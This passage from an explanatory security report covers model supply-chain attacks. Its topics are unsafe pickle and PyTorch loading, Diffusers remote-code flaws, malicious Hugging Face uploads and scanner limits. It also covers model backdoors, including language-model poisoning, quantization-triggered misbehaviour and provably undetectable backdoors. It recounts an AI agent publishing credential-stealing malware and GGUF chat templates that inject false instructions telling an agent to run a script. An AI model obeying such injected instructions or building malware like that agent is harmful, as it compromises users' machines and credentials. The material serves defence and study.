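The developers of all three libraries have since added allowlists. NVIDIA's version, in NeMo 2.3.2, first compares the requested name with a list of permitted packages, then imports the object and checks whether it is an expected class or comes from an expected module. Checking the name alone isn't enough, because a Python module also exposes whatever it has imported for its own use, so a dangerous function can be reached through the name of a trusted package. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden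 names, which is easy to get around for the same reason. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone, and by January 2026 the list wasn't yet in a released version.

Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025. It identified more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. Those that pass Hydra only their own settings, and nothing from a downloaded file, are not exposed.

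### PyTorch's weights_only setting

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but wrote a restricted loader for it. With weights_only=True, the loader accepts only the functions and classes needed for plain tensors and some basic types at step 3, instead of importing whatever the file names. It stops with an error at anything else. Developers can add more functions to the approved list. A PyTorch tool shows which ones a file would need without running the file, but it can miss types that the file constructs as it loads.

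Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files with weights_only=True by default, unless the developer supplies a different pickle module. Files that contain only a dictionary of tensors load as before. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice announcing the change, mikaylagawarecki warned that files containing whole networks would now fail to load, and told users to set weights_only=False for them. PyTorch's documentation still recommends this setting for old files that contain whole networks. The error message also lists it as the first option, with the caution that it can lead to arbitrary code execution and should be used only with files from trusted sources.

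If a developer has taken that option, an adopter can override it by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1. This applies the restricted loader to every torch.load call, including those in libraries the adopter didn't write. Files that store whole networks then stop loading, and the lock firm may learn from the error messages which of its models are stored that way.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, found that torch.load accepted TorchScript files even with weights_only=True. TorchScript saves a network in a form that can run outside the original program. Its files contain Python source code as well as pickles, according to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301*. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in how PyTorch handles these files and managed to run commands.

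OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists 2.5.1 as the last affected version and 2.6.0 as the first fixed one, so the fix arrived in the same release that made the setting the default. Careful users of older versions were most at risk of false confidence. They had turned the setting on themselves because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, as the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) traces it to two missing checks. PyTorch didn't check that objects were dictionaries before applying dictionary operations to them, or that the number of elements a file declared matched the data it contained. If a file declares a million numbers and contains ten, later code can read or write far outside the memory PyTorch set aside. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both problems.

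*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes what looks like the same size mismatch. Cherny's employer, the security company Cato Networks, reported it on December 23, 2025. The report was closed as out of scope on January 29, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 appeared. Cherny presents the problem as unresolved but doesn't mention version 2.10.0, so the account doesn't prove that current versions are still vulnerable.

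The Comparitech newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports on a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference in which researchers again used TorchScript files to reach a memory flaw despite PyTorch's weights_only=True setting. They demonstrated the attack on a live installation of the search software OpenSearch. The newsletter doesn't identify the PyTorch version, so the flaw may be new, or it may be an older one in software that nobody had updated.

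PyTorch's documentation warns that the setting doesn't protect against files that exhaust a machine's resources, and that memory corruption may still be possible. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. Still, turning a memory error into a working attack usually takes much more skill than naming a function in a pickle, which is the attack the setting blocks. The setting also causes little inconvenience for files that contain only weights.

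### trust_remote_code and the Diffusers flaws

Some publishers openly include code with their models, usually because the loading library does not yet support the network's design. Hugging Face's libraries run a repository's own Python files only if the developer passes trust_remote_code=True. Otherwise, loading stops and a message gives the code's address so that the developer can inspect it.

The setting doesn't limit what the code can do once the developer has agreed to run it. Another library can also turn the setting on for the developer. Cherny found that NeMo set trust_remote_code to True in several functions for importing models from Hugging Face. Importing a model through them ran any Python code that came with it, without warning. Cato reported this in September 2025, and it became public as CVE-2025-33236 in February 2026.

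In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and sound, a repository could run code even though the developer had never agreed. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced several flaws to the way Diffusers loaded a model:

1. It requested the configuration file from the hub.
2. It checked whether the repository required custom code, and stopped if the developer hadn't allowed any.
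3. It downloaded the other files with a separate request.
4. It read the configuration again from the local disk and worked out afresh whether there was custom code.
5. It loaded any code it found.

The check at step 2 and the loading at step 5 could disagree. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

In CVE-2026-44827, when the developer specified no custom code, step 4 converted Python's empty value, None, into text and looked for a file called None.py, which step 2 hadn't looked for. A repository containing that file passed the check and ran its code, even though the configuration looked normal.

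CVE-2026-45804 could be exploited by changing a repository's files between the two requests. By default, each request fetches the newest version of the repository. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, during which an attacker who controls the repository can add custom code that the check misses. The attacker has almost no chance of hitting one particular victim, but a popular repository offers many chances to hit someone. If 100,000 people a day download a model for the first time, evenly spread over the day, an average of 0.35 of them are in the gap at any moment. An attacker who changes the repository and restores it ten times would therefore catch three or four people on average. Developers who have fixed an exact revision or already have all the files on disk are not exposed.

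A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In the first, the custom code was in a different repository from the model, but Diffusers searched only the model's repository for code. In the second, the model was already in a local folder, so Diffusers skipped the download function. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the check was inside that function, so skipping the download also skipped the check. In the third, custom code for a single component of a locally stored model avoided the check in the same way.

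Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws on March 19, 2026, and Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on April 30. The new version runs the check at the point where Diffusers loads code, so the check now covers every route. Zaban and Shani published the details on July 27, almost three months after the fix. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers advise people who can't update to use only audited sources and to search local copies for unexpected Python files.

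Hugging Face has also acknowledged a related flaw in Transformers that affects developers who have already agreed to run a repository's code. Some of the library's loading functions record the repository version they started with but don't use that version when they fetch the code. This allows the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, to briefly substitute a malicious version. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file and that the developer should check it, but then runs the file anyway.

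### What practitioners expect from "safe" settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. They recruited respondents through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each of them saw four short scripts for loading a shared model, rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

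| Setting in the script | Average comfort | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 |

Respondents had some reason to feel safer with safe mode, because it blocks a real attack. The drop from 44 worried respondents to 8 is harder to justify, given what Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras. Of the nine respondents who gave cybersecurity as their main field, four were among the eight who were worried and five were not.

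With the settings off, both scripts allow a file to run arbitrary code, yet 44 people worried about the Keras script and only 28 about the PyTorch one. This may be because "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning, while "weights_only=False" sounds like a request for more of the model. The scripts used different frameworks, so other explanations are possible.

Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that scanners on sites such as Hugging Face would also make them more comfortable. However, Hugging Face labelled as "Safe" both of the Skops exploits that were concealed by a misleading list of types.

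Fifty-three volunteers can't represent everyone who loads models, and Digregorio and colleagues call their results indicative rather than representative. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch), but the tests can't correct for who chose to answer. Thirty-three respondents worked mainly in machine learning or AI, and people without that background who build products from downloaded models may judge the settings differently. The same people also rated both versions of each script, which differed only in one setting, and this may have led them to treat the setting as important. Comfort ratings also may not match behaviour, since someone who gives safe mode an 8 might still refuse to load a stranger's file on a machine that holds customer data.

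## Malicious uploads and what model scanners catch

In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, most practitioners said a hub's scanners would make them more comfortable loading a stranger's model. Those scanners look for code that could do harm, but plenty of such code is on a hub for innocent reasons.

A malicious upload is a file or repository that someone puts on a hub to harm the people who use it. A proof of concept also contains a working attack, but its author published it to demonstrate a weakness, and it normally does no damage. A merely risky file contains no attack but uses a format or function that could carry one, as distilbert-student does with its pickle file.

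Headline counts tend to mix the three. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The number of real attacks is far smaller. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024), JFrog found roughly 100 uploads in 2024 that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded, and considered 10 of them "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be proofs of concept from researchers or curious users.

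An uploader's intent can be hard to establish. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models, discovered by ReversingLabs, that had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new attack method. But they opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone else can send commands to the victim's machine. JFrog says researchers' demonstrations usually avoid such harm.

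*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar upload from March 2026. It was labelled as a Qwen language model but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which opened a reverse shell to a server in Singapore. The account name included the words "Testing Space", so this may have been an experiment too, but anyone who loaded the file risked giving a stranger control of their computer. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days.

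Users can also mistake a security demonstration for a malicious upload. In the Hugging Face discussion *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as malicious. Its publisher replied that the file demonstrated a missing size check in a program that reads GGUF files, and that this was clear from the repository's labels and documentation. The user withdrew the complaint and admitted to not having checked any of it.

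### A counterfeit OpenAI model

In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the publisher copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a start-up script. The script showed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command ultimately installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

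This attack didn't depend on a model format, because users ran the script themselves. The attacker kept the final malware, a password stealer, outside the repository and could replace it at any time without changing a file on the hub. A scanner that examined only the repository could have caught the attack only by recognising the script as suspicious.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the script, but the fake popularity probably helped attract real users.

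HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24. The repository names borrowed from well-known model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the counterfeit Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Malware that an AI agent published

On November 24, 2026, JFrog found a new account offering a supposedly fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the repository contained a credential stealer instead of usable weights. The stealer ran if a developer loaded the model with trust_remote_code=True, which allows a repository's own code to run. The publisher also put the stealer in two pickle files, which PyTorch's default settings would now block.

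Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to a public repository. JFrog learned from these secrets that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and the harmful part was ordinary Python code, which many legitimate repositories also contain. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

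The stealer sent what it collected to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a company that lets its servers exchange data with the hub might not have noticed the traffic. ThreatRoundup suggests allowing such servers to download from the hub but not write to it.

### Harmful chat templates in GGUF files

The five "uncensored" models that became known in November were GGUF files, which store no program code for the network. Düzgün (2026) attributes the models to two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

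Mir2k had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files. Software that runs GGUF models doesn't read past the weights, so the program did nothing by itself. On November 26, Mir2k changed the chat templates to instruct the models to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it unpacked and started the hidden program.

When a user's message included a certain phrase, the template in the three timdedid files inserted a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The files themselves contained no hidden program. ThreatRoundup gives the phrase as "What is", which is common enough that most users would eventually type it. The attack required an agent with permission to run commands.

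Chat templates can also be dangerous because they are written in Jinja2, which can execute Python if a program processes it without restrictions. JFrog notes that this doesn't happen in ollama or in llama-cpp-python from version 0.2.72 on. Those restrictions gave no protection here, since both accounts used the templates only to add text, which is their ordinary purpose. Models with safetensors weights can have the same problem, because their templates are in a separate file. However, a safetensors file can't carry a program after the weights, because the loader rejects files with leftover data.

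Outlets disagree about when Mir2k uploaded the two models. HeadTopics gives November 14 and 16, while ThreatRoundup says the account created its repositories on November 22. Düzgün's summary gives only the date of the template change, November 26. Either way, the models were available for at least four days before the templates became harmful. A check of the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong, so a hub needs to scan again whenever a publisher changes a file.

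The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27 and 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them on November 29, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün's article notes, although its headline calls the downloaders victims. Mir2k files downloaded before November 26 contained the hidden program but not the template that prompted users to start it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files while they were online.

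Attackers also use the hub as ordinary web hosting. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that led Roblox players to password-stealing malware. The attackers also created 201 model repositories, some of them empty. A count of "malicious models" might include the empty ones, although loading them could not infect anyone's computer.

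### How scanners examine a file

According to Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, lists the modules that pickle files import, and uses scanning services from Protect AI and JFrog. The same team's later paper, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), adds that Hugging Face announced a connection to the malware service VirusTotal in October 2025.

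Antivirus programs rely largely on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, such as a file's exact checksum or a distinctive sequence of bytes. Signatures rarely flag harmless files, but they may miss a new or rebuilt program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign in which attackers uploaded a slightly different build of the same Android program about every 15 minutes. Bitdefender, the security company that discovered the campaign, considered the program easier to recognise by its behaviour, which stayed the same.

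Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them and check the functions it names against a list. A scanner that uses a denylist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it. With an allowlist, the scanner flags every unlisted function, including harmless ones from little-known libraries. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 706 pickle-based Hugging Face models that the researchers considered benign, and on two sets of attack files that exploit blind spots in scanners.

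| Scanner | List | Benign files wrongly flagged | First attack set detected | Second attack set detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (Protect AI) | Forbidden functions | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | Both | 25.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Fickling (Trail of Bits) | Trusted functions | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. This makes ModelScan's low rate less impressive, because it could read only about 70% of the benign files, while the other two read nearly all of them. None of the scanners could read the first attack set, and Fickling couldn't read the second. An adopter who treats "could not scan" as a warning would therefore catch more of these attacks than the table suggests.

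Adjusting the lists can't remove both kinds of error, because benign and malicious files sometimes use the same function. Qin and colleagues give the example of getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but YOLO object detectors also use it to rebuild some of their components. A scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish these uses, so it must allow or block both.

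Some scanners have rules for particular formats. A rule for Keras might flag any Lambda layer. Digregorio and colleagues found that such rules misclassified harmless models with Lambda layers as dangerous. The scanners also labelled the researchers' two new exploits for Skops, a format that few attackers had used, as "Safe".

Scanner developers usually write detection rules after an attack is discovered. CVE-2025-1550 was a flaw that let Keras files run code despite safe mode. After it became public, Protect AI wrote detection rules for it and Hugging Face adopted them. Weeks later, other scanners on the hub still missed files that exploited the flaw, so a user could see a warning from one scanner and a clean result from another for the same file.

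A scanner can also run the file on an isolated machine and watch what happens. This can reveal an attack that no list or signature covers, if the attack activates during the test. It also requires strong isolation. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited the hub's system for processing uploads, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The attacker ran code on one processing machine, collected credentials there and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models. A scanner that opens untrusted files could be attacked in the same way, although the system exploited here wasn't a malware scanner.

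### PickleBall's loading policies

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to protect people who can't avoid pickle. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures are compatible because the first includes years of older models and the second includes only new ones. Publishers seem to be giving up pickle, but adopters still download a great deal of it.

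PyTorch's restricted loader is not always practical, because it can reject harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the loader would reject. One rejected file was a harmless language model made with flair, a text-processing library that turns the restricted loader off so that its own models work. Hugging Face's scanner also warned about the file's imports. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the file's instructions and flair's source code to find out that the warning was unnecessary.

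PickleBall automates that investigation in two steps:

1. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model, such as flair. From this it works out which types of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to restore them.
2. It replaces Python's pickle loader with one that permits only those types and functions.

A flair model can therefore use flair's functions, while a model from another library gets a different list of allowed functions. In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of 252 benign ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader opened 22% fewer benign files than PickleBall did. PickleBall slowed loading by about 2.6%.

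PickleBall's failure to load a fifth of harmless models is a serious inconvenience, especially for people who use YOLO models. Qin and colleagues point out that it rejected 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test. Users who need a rejected model will be tempted to switch the protection off. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might misuse the functions a policy permits, though this is harder than attacking when any Python function is allowed.

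### DITTO's use of context

DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, checks both which functions a pickle file names and how it uses them. It first locates the pickle data the same way the framework loading the model would. It then traces the objects that the file's instructions would create, without executing anything dangerous. It extracts the points where the file imports, calls or alters something sensitive, and an automated analysis assesses whether each is consistent with rebuilding a model. The output includes the evidence, so a person can check the verdict.

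In three test runs on 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected all the malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the benign ones, or about seven. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.966. The best existing scanner scored 0.776.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers had studied these kinds of attack before they designed the scanner, and some of the malicious files used a method the researchers had discovered. An attacker who has read about DITTO could look for weaknesses in it, and the test doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

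### Watching what a model does to the machine

The 2026 paper by Digregorio and colleagues presents MOAT, which observes a model file's effects and ignores its format. MOAT divides a model's use into loading, inference (when the model processes inputs) and training. In each phase, a benign model needs very little from the operating system. The lock's face model, for example, has to read its weights file while loading, but it doesn't need to start another program when it compares two faces.

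The researchers' implementation, RE-MOAT, runs the model and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It translates these into actions, such as opening a file or a network connection, and flags any action that isn't on the list for the current phase. This can reveal an attack even in an unfamiliar format, because code that steals a password still has to read it.

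RE-MOAT detected all 31 exploits in the main test, including four based on a vulnerability that was not yet public. The researchers also reported no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. They obtained the same perfect result on 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study.

The evidence on false alarms is much stronger than the evidence on detection. If the 77,974 models were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate would very probably be below 1 in 25,000. But there were only 31 exploits, and a scanner that misses 9% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The exploits weren't a random sample either, since many were variations on the same eight published vulnerabilities.

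Some malware also behaves differently when it detects that it may be under analysis. The password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for signs of a virtual machine, which analysts often use to isolate malware, and Mir2k's hidden program made similar checks. RE-MOAT would probably also have missed the harmful GGUF templates, because loading and running those models did nothing unusual to the computer. The damage came later, when a user pasted a command or an agent followed an instruction. The researchers limit their claims to models that attack the host machine directly.

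### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. The share of its alerts that are real is:

p · d / [ p · d + (1 − p) · f ]

Here p is the share of files that are malicious, d is the share of malicious files that the scanner detects, and f is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags.

Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and found the five malicious models, according to ThreatRoundup. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining templates would raise about 5,722 false alarms, and fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts would be real. If an analyst needed ten minutes per alert, checking every alert would take about 950 hours.

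The number of harmful templates is uncertain. The undated web page *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. It counts any template that secretly changes a model's answers, which seems broader than Düzgün's definition, and it gives no independent check of the 24. Even at that rate, only about 1.3% of the hypothetical scanner's alerts would be correct.

In DITTO's test, by comparison, about 93% of the scanner's alerts were correct, mainly because the researchers had made nearly 9% of the files malicious. If only 1 in 10,000 files were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of its alerts would be correct.

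Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 popular pickle files, of which 2,998 were marked "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They treated all 21 as benign in their tests, which would make every "unsafe" label in this sample a false alarm. Developers who see many such warnings may well learn to ignore them.

A hub can reduce the work of reviewing files by grouping identical ones. Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized (compressed) models on Hugging Face in January 2026, but only around 2,600 distinct chat templates among them. Reviewers could read each template once and then focus on new or changed ones.

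An adopter can also consider the source, because p varies by publisher. Suppose that 1 in 100 models from week-old accounts with famous names is malicious (an invented figure). About half of the alerts from the scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would then be correct. If the lock firm gets an alert on a face model from such an account, it should discard the file. If the alert is for a model that a known laboratory published years ago, a false alarm is much more likely, and the firm can have someone examine the flagged function before deciding.

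## Backdoors hidden in a model's weights or structure

A model file can be free of malware and still contain a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input includes a trigger, such as a phrase or a pair of glasses. File scanners look for code, so they can't detect a backdoor in a face model whose file contains only numbers.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures, and an attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced an attack by Chen and colleagues in which a face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The network's clean accuracy was 97.8%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

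Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy. If the lock firm tests such a model on 10,000 photos, it will see about 220 errors and probably be satisfied. If three people in the photos happen to be wearing the trigger sunglasses, the firm will see three more errors, which won't stand out from the rest.

Chen's network picked from a fixed list of people, but the lock compares embeddings of residents whom the model's publisher has never seen. A malicious publisher could still train the model to give every face in those sunglasses nearly the same embedding. The attacker would also need one enrolled picture with that embedding, for example of a guest who wore the sunglasses at enrolment. The lock would then open for anyone wearing the same sunglasses.

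A backdoor affects only the model's outputs, while malware in a model file attacks the computer that loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends ordinary malware scanning only for the latter. Backdoors also differ from ordinary errors, such as a face model confusing two sisters, because an attacker chose when they occur. Bias is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. A face model may do worse on one ethnic group because its training data included few people from that group. A firm using the model can discover this by testing enough people from each group, but it can't test for a trigger it doesn't know about.

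Some backdoors look like bias. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and normally about everything else. The trigger is the subject itself, so a reader couldn't tell whether someone had planted the hostility or the model had learned it from its training text.

### Poisoned training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. It examined the risk to people who pay someone else to train a network or who adapt a pretrained one. In a typical attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and labels them falsely. Training then runs as usual, and the network learns to associate the trigger with the false label while also learning its real task.

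Early triggers were often visible patches. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes newer attacks on face recognition that use makeup, hats and glasses, which attract no attention at a front door. A separate network that checks for photos and masks can also contain a backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) uses data poisoning to attack such detectors, so the lock firm would have to trust the source of its detector as well.

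Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage, which made attacks on large language models seem impractical because even 0.1% of the training text is an enormous amount of writing.

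Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (mostly weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

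The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

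An attacker could easily write 250 web pages, but would still have to get them into a developer's training data. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it during training. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The lock firm also can't use the figure of 250 to work out how many photos someone would need to poison a face model.

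### Altered weights and altered structure

A malicious publisher can also edit the weights of a finished model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried this on language models from 14 architecture families, changing only a small part of each model. Some were harder to alter than others, but Tanveer cautions that this result applies to the methods tried and doesn't show that any model is immune.

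Other backdoors are in a network's structure, meaning its layers and the connections between them. For example, a designer can add a branch that does nothing until a certain pattern appears in the input image, then overrides the network's answer. Retraining changes the weights but leaves the branch in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced this type of backdoor and showed that it survives retraining. According to a later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), it survives even if the adopter discards all the weights and trains the network from scratch.

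*ShadowLogic* (2025) applies the idea to ONNX files. An attacker can add a condition to the file's operator graph using only valid operators, so a scanner that looks for forbidden operators would find nothing. The documentation of ONNX Runtime, which runs these files, describes no built-in way to sign a graph or check its integrity. The lock firm can avoid this type of backdoor by taking the network's definition from an established library and only the weights from the model's publisher.

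### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. Different weights can become identical in the process. For instance, 1.6 and 2.3 both become 2 when rounded to whole numbers. An attacker can therefore change the original weights without changing the rounded ones.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) hid malicious behaviour that appears when a model is quantized to the GGUF format. They trained a malicious model, then retrained it to behave well at full precision while keeping most weights within ranges that would probably round to the same values as before. The person who quantizes the model may be an honest volunteer who publishes compressed copies for others.

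The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, quantized mostly to 4 bits per weight.

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original model, which might attract users. The attack also worked on two smaller Qwen models and on nine GGUF variants. It worked only partly with two other quantization methods, where the insecure code mostly returned but the McDonald's mentions almost disappeared.

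These backdoors need no trigger in the input, so normal tests on the quantized model can expose them. The lock firm may well quantize its face model to fit a small processor, and should then test the version it installs rather than the one it downloaded. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security. But the best amount differed tenfold between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and too much noise makes a model worse. An adopter would have to find the right amount by experiment.

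### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. They compare a classifier h from honest training with a classifier h̃ from an attacker who keeps a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

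| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] | ≈ 0

where D outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. In other words, the test accuses honest and backdoored models equally often.

Their most general result concerns a black-box inspector, who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the inspector would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Most of cryptography rests on the same assumption.

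Someone inspecting the model might find the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it. The attacker also needs precise control of the input, which is plausible for a photo uploaded through the lock's enrolment app. Camera noise would probably corrupt a signature held up at the door, unless the attacker designed it to tolerate errors.

A white-box inspector has the weights, the structure and even the training data. The proof for this case covers much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. One of them computes

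h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the gᵢ from a distribution chosen so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine, their sum and the network's answer.

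Telling the rigged gᵢ from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of one-layer network under a different assumption. Anyone who has both an input and its triggered version can steal the key by subtracting one from the other.

The white-box proof doesn't cover the deep networks that adopters download, in which training changes nearly all the weights. It also doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the signature backdoor can, because an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) never changes the network. An adopter who tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice that it wasn't learning.

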